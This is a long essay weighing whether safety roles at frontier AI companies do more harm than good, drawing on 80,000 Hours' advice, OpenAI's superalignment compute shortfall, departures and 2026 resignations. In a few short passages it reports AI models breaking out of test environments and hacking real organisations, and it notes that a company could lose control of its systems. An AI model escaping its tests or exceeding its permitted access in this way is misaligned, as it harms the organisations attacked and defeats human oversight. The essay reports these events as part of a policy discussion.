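# Is working on safety at a frontier AI company net negative? 80,000 Hours, pause advocates and the people who left

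## What "net negative" means, and what 80,000 Hours advises

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have acknowledged that the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and employ people in safety roles to make that less likely. Some do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Others write the company's rules for releasing risky models, or protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

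People who fear such a catastrophe disagree about whether to take these jobs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, thinks some of the jobs are probably among the highest-impact ones. Pause advocates want a halt to frontier AI development, usually through an international treaty, until it can proceed safely. Some, such as the campaigner Holly Elmore, say the jobs help the companies race by making them look responsible. People usually call a job that does this kind of damage "net negative", and they use the phrase to mean at least three things.

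### Worse than what?

In its plainest sense, "net negative" means that the work does more harm than good overall. It can also mean that taking the job leaves the world worse than declining it would, which depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you said no. Sometimes people mean only that the job is worse than the best alternative open to the person, which can be true even of a job that does a lot of good.

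An example with invented numbers shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose a safety role produces 4 units of benefit through better research and 6 units of harm by helping the company move faster, for a net harm of 2. If the job would otherwise stay empty, taking it leaves the world 2 units worse off. But if the company would otherwise hire someone less careful, who would produce 1 unit of benefit and the same 6 of harm, the net harm without you would be 5, so taking the job leaves the world 3 units better off. If you could do 5 units of good somewhere else, going there would be better in both cases.

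| Your choice (invented numbers) | If the seat stays empty | If a less careful person takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | −2 | −2 |
| Decline and do nothing comparable | 0 | −5 |
| Decline and do 5 units of good elsewhere | 5 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the work does harm on balance. Taking the job is still better than staying at home, but going elsewhere is better than either, so two people could disagree about this job while each says something true.

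The result depends on guesses about what other people would do. If you decline and there is a 40% chance that the company hires the less careful person instead, staying at home has an expected value of −2, the same as taking the job. Above 40%, taking the job is better. The comparison also has to account for replaceability at the outside employer, which has other applicants. If its next choice would have done 3 of your 5 units, going there adds only 2, while keeping the less careful person out of the company adds 3, so the company job is better.

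### The review and its two versions

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* is 80,000 Hours' main advice on the question. The organisation published it in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024. The recommendation in both versions is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours believes that working at a frontier AI company is the highest-impact option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs might be extremely harmful.

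The current version of the review draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts. It links to a write-up of one of them, *Anonymous advice*. For that survey, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI risk should be open to roles that advance AI capabilities, and 11 answered. One wrote that the first-order effect of capabilities work is to "hasten the destruction of everything". Another thought that the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than the employee's contribution to capabilities does harm. The answers are useful for seeing where people disagree, but they are weak evidence of how common each view is, because 80,000 Hours picked people it knew to hold a range of views and half of them did not reply. The question was also about capabilities work, and a person could oppose all of that and still favour safety roles.

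80,000 Hours has become warier of work at frontier AI companies since it first published its advice. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024), cross-posting *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* to the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about such work. They decided on the update in May 2024, the month OpenAI lost the leaders of its main long-term safety team. In the earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk, which it has since changed to "some". It had also guessed that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could even help. It now gives a rule of thumb against any work whose primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. It calls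 this rule "pretty reasonable", though not always decisive.

Other changes in the later version go in the same direction. The list of jobs to avoid is longer, and new passages cover replaceability, OpenAI's conduct and places to work instead. Both versions recommend an article by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, but only the later one discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

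Edits since August 2024 look minor. A copy of the page from 2 September 2026 links to an essay from November 2025, but it still lists the leading companies "as of summer 2024", with Meta among the top four. It also puts very powerful AI "potentially in the next few decades", whereas Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, expects that people may be sharing the world with agents smarter than any human "within the next couple of years". This difference matters because several of the review's arguments depend on how much time is left.

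### The jobs it favours and the jobs it warns against

80,000 Hours favours four kinds of work:

- technical safety research and engineering, including alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model)
- some governance research and advocacy
- designing and running company policies for safe release, such as responsible scaling policies, which link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it must have
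- information security, especially protecting model weights

80,000 Hours thinks a person in one of these roles can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall, because the roles target specific dangers. It guesses that securing powerful systems is good at any company, however irresponsible.

80,000 Hours advises people to avoid nearly all other roles unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about them. These roles include research on making models more powerful, as well as product, marketing, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations. It makes an exception for supporting jobs with a safety purpose, such as an operations role that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

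Most of the open jobs seem to fall on the wrong side of this line. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of the roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%. They gave no separate figure for safety, and postings are a poor guide to existing staff. Still, an applicant who would take any job at Anthropic is not following 80,000 Hours' advice. The organisation has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles.

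The main argument for doing safety work inside a frontier company is that employees may get stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure and stronger collaborators than outsiders do. Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, added in a May 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, that a safety idea does little unless somebody sees it through into the product, and that insiders are well placed to do that. Todd also named Redwood Research, an outside group, as a pioneer of AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are not trustworthy. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that access matters more for alignment than for interpretability, because researchers still understand so little about the insides of any model that outsiders can learn a lot from openly available ones. That seems right, and if so, whether safety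 research needs frontier access depends on the project.

### The acceleration argument

80,000 Hours' main argument against working at these companies is that most jobs there speed up the development of very powerful general AI, either directly through research or indirectly through sales and investment. The companies are trying to build such AI and might succeed fairly soon. It would carry substantial risks, and faster development leaves people less time to reduce them. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument "very powerful", then qualifies it in several ways.

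For safety roles, the most important qualification is that alignment research can also speed up AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This made models easier to control, but also far more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours accepts this and would still guess that a lot of alignment research lowers risk on net, though it concedes that people disagree sharply about which research has done so. It does not measure the net effect, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since that would mean comparing the world with one in which nobody had invented the technique.

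*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the safety scores closely tracked capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. This is a reason to distrust some of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that any particular safety project speeds up AI development.

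In the comments under the post by 80,000 Hours and Koehler, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, proposed asking how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety, because he thinks the usual question is the wrong one. Nanda struggled to think of any useful safety work that has no effect on capabilities. For example, a model that doesn't deceive its users is a better product. Yonatan Cale, another commenter, replied that researchers could keep their results private, above all from the frontier companies. Nanda answered that the work only matters if the companies use it, so secrecy would limit acceleration but give up most of the benefit.

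Nanda's test is better than asking for zero effect on capabilities, but it leaves open what ratio is good enough. A safety researcher could also pass it easily and still cause harm in another way. One anonymous expert in the 80,000 Hours survey pointed out that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of later trouble, or encourages a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have judged too risky.

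80,000 Hours also distinguishes between kinds of capabilities work. Its impression in 2024 was that training larger models on more data did most to hasten transformative AI, and that work after the main training run (post-training), such as fine-tuning, did less. That distinction is now out of date. Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was hiring several people to train new capabilities by building reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. OpenAI was recruiting for similar work. Researchers in post-training therefore have less reason than in 2024 to assume their work does little to hasten transformative AI.

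Another argument for moving faster now is the risk of a hardware overhang. If AI research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, developers can use all the accumulated chips at once when research picks up again, and progress may be faster and more dangerous than if it had never slowed. On this view, some acceleration now makes later progress more gradual and leaves more time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous themselves. The argument assumes that the chip supply grows more or less independently of AI progress. In practice, the companies' success helps pay for the chips, and OpenAI had 21 open roles for designing its own. 80,000 Hours notes in a footnote that OpenAI has used this kind of reasoning to defend moving quickly while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large ventures in computing hardware. An overhang is a real possibility,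 but it is a weak justification for speed when the company offering it is helping to create one.

The last caveat is that if an unusually responsible company exists, helping it move faster might keep less cautious developers from taking the lead, and then even a job in sales could be good. 80,000 Hours notes that this applies only if you believe there is such a company. Its review cites AI Lab Watch, a site that scored the companies' safety conduct and at the time ranked Anthropic first. But 80,000 Hours also warns that all the companies face the same commercial pressure, which will make them behave more alike. Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote after leaving that competition drives every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Cale raised a related problem for career advisers in the comments on 80,000 Hours' first version. Advisers might help one careful company stay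 ahead by sending people there, but if they send people to several competing companies, they might just speed up the race.

A safety role does not need this caveat, provided its own benefits are large enough. The caveat matters to people in the other jobs.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

80,000 Hours thinks the replaceability argument "isn't that strong". The argument is that taking a slightly harmful job makes no difference, because many people apply to these companies and someone else would do it. But an offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the runner-up, which would increase the harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably adds to the total work done. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model anyway, and there is a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work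 yourself even if it would happen without you.

The worked example is consistent with this because skill there adds benefit without adding harm. Both people do 6 units of harm, and taking the job gained 3 units because the runner-up would do less good. That is plausible for a safety role, but in a capabilities job, skill makes the harm bigger. If you would produce 1 unit of benefit and 6 of harm, and a weaker engineer 1 and 4, taking the job leaves the world 2 units worse off, even though the company fills the seat either way. So 80,000 Hours is right to reject the excuse for capabilities work, though a commenter, JackM, replying to 80,000 Hours and Koehler, found its treatment too short for an argument that "really is pivotal". JackM's counterexample was a safety-conscious engineer in a capabilities role who cooperates more with the safety teams and raises concerns that the runner-up would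 not. That could happen, but anyone who wanted the job would have a reason to claim it.

I would put less weight on the claim that replaceability is too hard to model. Judging whether taking a job is better than declining it requires some guess about who would otherwise do the work, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that nobody would. For safety roles that assumption may be roughly right, since 80,000 Hours describes them as very hard to hire for. But then applicants can't justify taking the job by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise take it, and the decision depends on whether the work itself does more good than harm.

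### Career capital and golden handcuffs

A job can also help someone do more good later by giving them skills, contacts and credentials, which 80,000 Hours calls career capital. The organisation thinks frontier AI companies are among the best places to get career capital for AI safety. Its *What should you do next?* gives examples of people who left OpenAI and used their experience elsewhere. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are hand-picked successes, and nobody has counted the people who meant to leave but stayed.

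Career capital takes time to become useful. Someone who expects transformative AI in twenty years can spend three years learning, but on Benton's timeline those three years could be all the time left. The career capital argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, at least for people who share Benton's forecast.

It is also the argument most open to abuse, because people can use it to justify a harmful job now with good they may never do later. For that reason, 80,000 Hours is "wary" of it, without ruling it out, and recommends looking hard for somewhere else to learn. On 80,000 Hours' own podcast, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it very reasonable to join a company for safety work that is truly safety work, but "indefensible and insane" to build frontier systems for career capital if you share Mowshowitz's view of the risk. Cale quoted these remarks under the post by 80,000 Hours and Koehler.

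The personal risks are less visible from outside. One is that people change their minds for bad reasons. An expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours described how someone might join to learn, make friends among AI researchers, come to admire the systems, and end up thinking the risk is overblown without hearing an argument they would have accepted at the start. Another risk is "golden handcuffs", where high pay that often rewards staying leads some people to remain longer than they think they should. A financial stake can also put off later employers that prize independence, such as governments and outside evaluators. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

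80,000 Hours suggests keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to quit. In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, Todd recommended writing down in advance what would make you leave, and showing it to friends who will hold you to it. This is sensible, but it relies on people judging their own resistance to pressure, which they are bad at. One commenter on the 2024 revision worried that readers would think the warnings were meant for somebody else, and wanted the verdict to be "it's complicated, but err on the side of not joining".

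### The alternative

A safety role that does good can still be the wrong choice for someone with a better option, and there are more options now than in 2023. 80,000 Hours lists think tanks, university groups, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It does not claim that work outside the AI companies is always as effective.

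Some people with similar worries have joined frontier AI companies, and others have left them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a grantmaker to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Less than a year later, Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR.

Todd told Cognitive Revolution that much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think an existential catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely, and see no real hope in alignment research, want an indefinite pause and regard work at the companies as useless or harmful to that goal. Those who think AI is coming regardless, and that humanity will probably get through, want to improve the odds and are much keener on the jobs. In the worked example, the two camps would already disagree about the 4 units of benefit, before considering the 6 units of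 harm. Todd wants some people to build support for a pause and others to prepare for a world without one. That is a reasonable way for a movement to hedge, but someone with a job offer still has to choose between the two.

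## Can safety staff change a company from inside? The OpenAI departures of 2024 and what followed

A safety role does little good if the company ignores the work. The 4 units of benefit in the worked example rest on the assumption that the company won't. OpenAI's superalignment team is a well-documented test of that assumption, because OpenAI announced what it would give the team, and people who worked there later told reporters what the team got.

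### The promise of a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on a vast scale, which would take a lot of computing power, or compute. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years.

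OpenAI's promise of compute was vaguer than it sounds. It covered 20% of only the compute the company had secured by July 2023, and it had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, so it could have counted some work by other teams toward the 20%.

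Even so, six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and when the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

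The gap is hard to state exactly because the two percentages have different bases, since OpenAI's total compute was not fixed at its July 2023 level. OpenAI does not seem to have planned to make up the shortfall later, though a company could argue that it can't break a four-year promise in the first year. It closed the team after ten months. When Leike complained about the shortfall, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

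The team also depended heavily on Sutskever. In November 2023 he and the rest of OpenAI's board majority voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for compute. Five sources said access to compute got worse after the board fight, while another said it had been bad from the beginning. If the team needed a co-founder's backing to get compute, a new recruit is unlikely to have much say over it.

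Leike later told The New Yorker that the 20% promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". That implies OpenAI's leaders wanted to keep these researchers, which gave the researchers some leverage. But for a while the leaders could keep them with just a promise, which was much cheaper than providing the chips.

### Leike's resignation

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever's farewell message was warm and expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of the work people do). Leike's message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *OpenAI: Exodus*, was critical. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that OpenAI had for years let safety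 take "a backseat to shiny products".

Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do". In a longer reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cited the care taken over GPT-4 and the company's new framework for assessing dangerous models. They also wrote that it would be fine if meeting their safety bar delayed releases, but they did not mention the 20% of computing power promised to Leike's team.

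OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. This wasn't necessarily bad for safety, because researchers who sit with the people building models may find it easier to get their ideas used. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this possibility seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. That September, OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated goal of benefiting humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company later broke up that team and reassigned all seven members.

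When Leike left OpenAI, he told the colleagues who stayed that he believed they could change its culture. Before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", as Fortune (2024) reported, working on several of the same problems. Leike's statement is strong evidence about OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, but he did not argue against safety jobs at frontier AI companies in general. His next job suggests he thought the work had better prospects at a competitor.

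Leike's departure made the problem public but did not get the team its compute. OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee that month, perhaps in response to the criticism, but a committee that makes recommendations is a much smaller concession than a fifth of the compute.

### The agreements not to criticise OpenAI

Within hours of Leike's statement, a story was spreading about the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees, which Kelsey Piper of Vox had obtained. Employees had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. The document banned them for life from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public information, and from admitting that the ban existed. Many would have expected only a routine waiver of legal claims.

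Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the governance team in April, refused to sign. According to Mowshowitz, this meant giving up equity that was 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal helped make the terms public.

Altman said that he had not known about the threat to cancel equity and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that the company had never carried it out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) described a staff meeting on 22 May at which Altman and other executives took questions about the contract. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a day later the company told former employees it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also freed most of them from the ban on criticising the company, except those it had promised not to criticise in return.

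This is the clearest case of OpenAI staff forcing a change, and it took less than a week. Former employees deserve most of the credit, because they supplied the evidence and Kokotajlo had taken the financial loss. Current employees helped by raising concerns once the story was out. But the change was to a contract, and it did not require OpenAI to delay a model or give up any chips.

The non-disparagement agreements also make earlier departures harder to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing may have been content, or may have kept quiet because they had signed one.

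### How many left, and why

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports the best available count of the departures, an estimate by one former employee, Kokotajlo. He estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by late August 2024. The count misses later departures, such as that of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, who left in October.

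Not every departure was a protest. Mowshowitz had listed seven safety researchers who left in the six months to May, and OpenAI had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. William Saunders, another of the seven, at first answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so losing nearly half the safety staff did not necessarily halve the research.

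Explaining why he left, Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over which research on AI risk it published. He said the plan in 2022 had been to test models for long-term dangers, get companies to make voluntary commitments, and use those as a template for laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan.

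Yet he did not regret joining. He thought he had learned useful things and "probably made a positive difference", though he wished he had left sooner. People tend to judge their own careers generously, so this is weak evidence that the job did good. It does suggest that a safety role can be worth taking and later stop being worth keeping, which a single judgment about whether to join doesn't capture.

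### The resignations of 2026

Three people who left frontier AI companies in 2026 had quite different jobs. Only one, Jacob Coxon, was plainly doing capabilities work, and his resignation got by far the most attention.

Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his September resignation post, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had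 quit two months before any of his equity vested, so it is hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value.

80,000 Hours already advises against jobs like Coxon's. His resignation is evidence about how the companies behave, and it may have slowed Anthropic slightly, but it doesn't show whether safety researchers there should leave too.

Benton left a safety role at Anthropic for METR to show that independent checks are possible. He supports managing the pace of AI progress but doubts that the political will for it can exist while outsiders can't see what happens at the frontier. He wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He did not say that his research at Anthropic had been useless. His new job still depends partly on the companies, since outside investigators need access. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reported that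 Anthropic had hired METR to investigate incidents in which its models broke out of test environments and compromised at least three organisations.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says that Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's account is relevant because the job was to document the company's safety work. But a broken culture could be a reason for careful people to leave or for more of them to work there.

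Some of those who stayed agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that current models posed a low risk, but that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Marks said AI companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

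The people who left and the people who stayed mostly agree about the danger. Benton described former colleagues as feeling trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's staying at Anthropic both helped move public opinion that week, and no one can separate their effects. Newton reported 159 million views for Coxon's post and 41 million for Hubinger's reply. Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, without anything like that response, which suggests that the resignation made the difference. But Coxon's post was striking partly because Hubinger, a senior person still at Anthropic, confirmed it. The post also followed a summer in which AI models had hacked real companies during tests.

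### What insiders have changed

On 80,000 Hours' podcast, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has argued for working inside a frontier company. Nanda's point in the earlier exchange about secrecy, that safety research only matters if the companies use it, suggests that a researcher may have some influence without winning an argument with the chief executive, if a technique requires few resources and product teams want it.

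There is good evidence that safety staff can change a company by staying and doing safety work. Leike's team at OpenAI produced InstructGPT, which he described as the first large language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Goldman noted that AGI safety researchers had devised some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons.

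But these changes also made the products better. Mowshowitz observed in 2024 that most safety work at OpenAI outside the superalignment team was easy to justify on business grounds. The superalignment team competed with products for chips and lost. Safety staff therefore seem most able to change a company when the change costs it little, which is a serious limit if the worst dangers require expensive precautions.

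Staff can sometimes get more by threatening to leave. According to The New Yorker, executives in OpenAI's early years discussed raising money by playing governments off against one another, but dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, then an adviser at the company, thought Altman gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman has said the idea was not serious. If Hedley is right, the employees had influence because they still worked there and might leave. People who have decided to stay whatever happens would have less of this leverage.

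In July 2026 a larger group, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised hacks, "partly in response" to the letter. This is the best recent evidence that employees can influence a company by staying, although the hacks gave both companies another strong reason to pause, and not all the signatories were safety staff. The effect was also limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

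Insiders tried something more ambitious with responsible scaling policies, which turned a safety idea into company rules. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's abilities. Competitors followed, OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with a similar policy in May 2024. Leaving also played some part, because Anthropic's founders had quit OpenAI partly over safety.

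Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to an article about the company's critics that The Next Web published that November. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, had described the underlying problem a year earlier. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that even if one company truly wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. A policy that a company can rewrite is least reliable when keeping to it would mean falling behind. Anthropic's remaining rules may still do some good, but anyone who joined because of the promise to pause lost that reason for working there.

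OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 in September 2026. Safety staff may have pushed for that, but companies also abandon models for technical or commercial reasons, so the cancellation alone does not show that the staff had influence.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The decision followed the resignations, months of warnings from current staff and growing outside pressure, but the order of events does not show which of these mattered. The gain may be small. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone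 dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

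## Is a job listing an endorsement? The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

Most of the argument about the 80,000 Hours job board has been about whether it should advertise certain jobs, although the critics often also doubted that people should take them. A person can believe that somebody should take a safety role at OpenAI and still object to a careers adviser advertising it. Someone deciding about a job can weigh what they know about the company, their own skills and their other offers, but an advertisement reaches everyone who opens the page, including people who have never heard of the superalignment team.

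### Early complaints

In May 2023 a forum user called Remmelt emailed 80,000 Hours about the jobs it listed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some had little to do with safety, such as IT support at OpenAI and prompt engineering at Anthropic. Remmelt also thought applicants needed a warning. 80,000 Hours described the jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and a visitor could click through to an application without reading its longer advice. Staff removed one listing and pointed Remmelt to that advice.

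Remmelt made his criticism public in February 2024, arguing that even technical safety research at these companies does net harm. 80,000 Hours staff took down one more job and defended the rest. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original version of the career review, replied that working at one of the companies could be "the best career step for some of our readers", even outside safety. That July, Remmelt described these exchanges in the comments on *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) and complained that 80,000 Hours had tightened its listings only after the superalignment team fell apart.

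Remmelt was right about the non-safety jobs. 80,000 Hours now tells readers to avoid most of them, largely for reasons already available in 2023. The broader claim that alignment research is harmful needs more support, because a badly chosen IT listing isn't evidence for it.

### Raemon's case against listing OpenAI

Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI altogether, citing the broken compute promise, the non-disparagement agreements and former employees' doubts about the company's safety culture. Raemon also cited Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman repeatedly gave the board false information about the company's safety processes.

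Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good at OpenAI, but thought it took unusual skill. They would have to work well with the leadership without absorbing its outlook, and distinguish research that lowers the risk of catastrophe from research that mostly improves the next product. They would also need to know the company's history and arrive with a plan. A job board doesn't select for any of this. In the comments, Raemon guessed that joining OpenAI was worth discussing only for people at about the 99.5th percentile of effective altruists, or one in 200. (Effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, tries to find the most effective ways of helping others.)

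JackM thought the necessary social skills were common in the movement. Neither JackM nor Raemon had data. But OpenAI has no reason to hire for independence from its leadership, so if Raemon is roughly right, most of the people a listing persuades will be unsuited to the job.

Raemon also described what would restore some trust. Altman's departure would count for a lot. Short of that, Raemon wanted other senior leaders or new board members to acknowledge what OpenAI had done wrong, hold Altman accountable, and explain what would make them change their plans for building larger models. An apology from Altman would not be enough, and neither would a new safety team, since OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good. Ben Millwood, a commenter, doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry much about the job board. Raemon agreed, and was more concerned about what the listings led people in AI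 safety to believe.

### What counts as a safety job?

Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. Barnes had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise preventing a catastrophe, but did not see the board as endorsing organisations. Its purpose was to show people roles where they could work on a major problem or gain the skills to do so later, sometimes at organisations whose mission Barnes disagreed with. After that spring's news, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, "a small percentage" of the jobs the company advertised. That fits Denain and Hutcheson's later count for the research group Epoch AI, in which research of every kind was a small share of OpenAI's openings.

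Barnes's case is strongest for information security. Even a reckless company wants to keep its models from competitors, and the world is safer if the models don't leak. A security engineer can therefore do useful work for leaders who don't care about catastrophe, which the superalignment researchers could not do. Raemon disagreed only weakly and didn't pursue the point.

Barnes argued that it was good to have talented people in safety research roles even if they "play second fiddle to capabilities work". Raemon suspected that some of the roles were safetywashing, with OpenAI calling ordinary product or capabilities work "alignment". One live advertisement was for an Alignment Science researcher who wanted to keep powerful AI under human control and was keen to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was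 really a capabilities job.

Barnes was increasingly judging whole teams rather than single advertisements. Going by OpenAI's descriptions, Barnes was happy to list Alignment Science and also Preparedness, which tracks catastrophic risks from the company's models. Safety Systems was more doubtful, because safety work there could blend into product work. Barnes said that 80,000 Hours already left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded like safety but might not be, and named two findings that would count against listing a team:

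- the team publishes no relevant safety research within about a year
- OpenAI changes the team's stated goal to focus less on safety

These tests are too easy to pass. The superalignment team published research and kept its goal throughout, while managers refused its requests for chips. Raemon added that a team might sincerely believe its own description and still be wrong about whether its work will help with far more powerful systems. Asking people who had recently left a team what resources it got and whether anyone used its findings would be more informative.

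At least two of the teams still existed in March 2026, when 80,000 Hours named Preparedness and Safety Systems among OpenAI's safety and governance teams. The *Opportunities Board*, a separate site that takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers charity, Probably Good, later listed a Preparedness job modelling catastrophic risks at a salary of $325,000. 80,000 Hours did not name Alignment Science, although OpenAI has since advertised for a misalignment researcher. OpenAI has told applicants for one alignment job that they can publish results that advance the wider science, which leaves the company to decide which results qualify.

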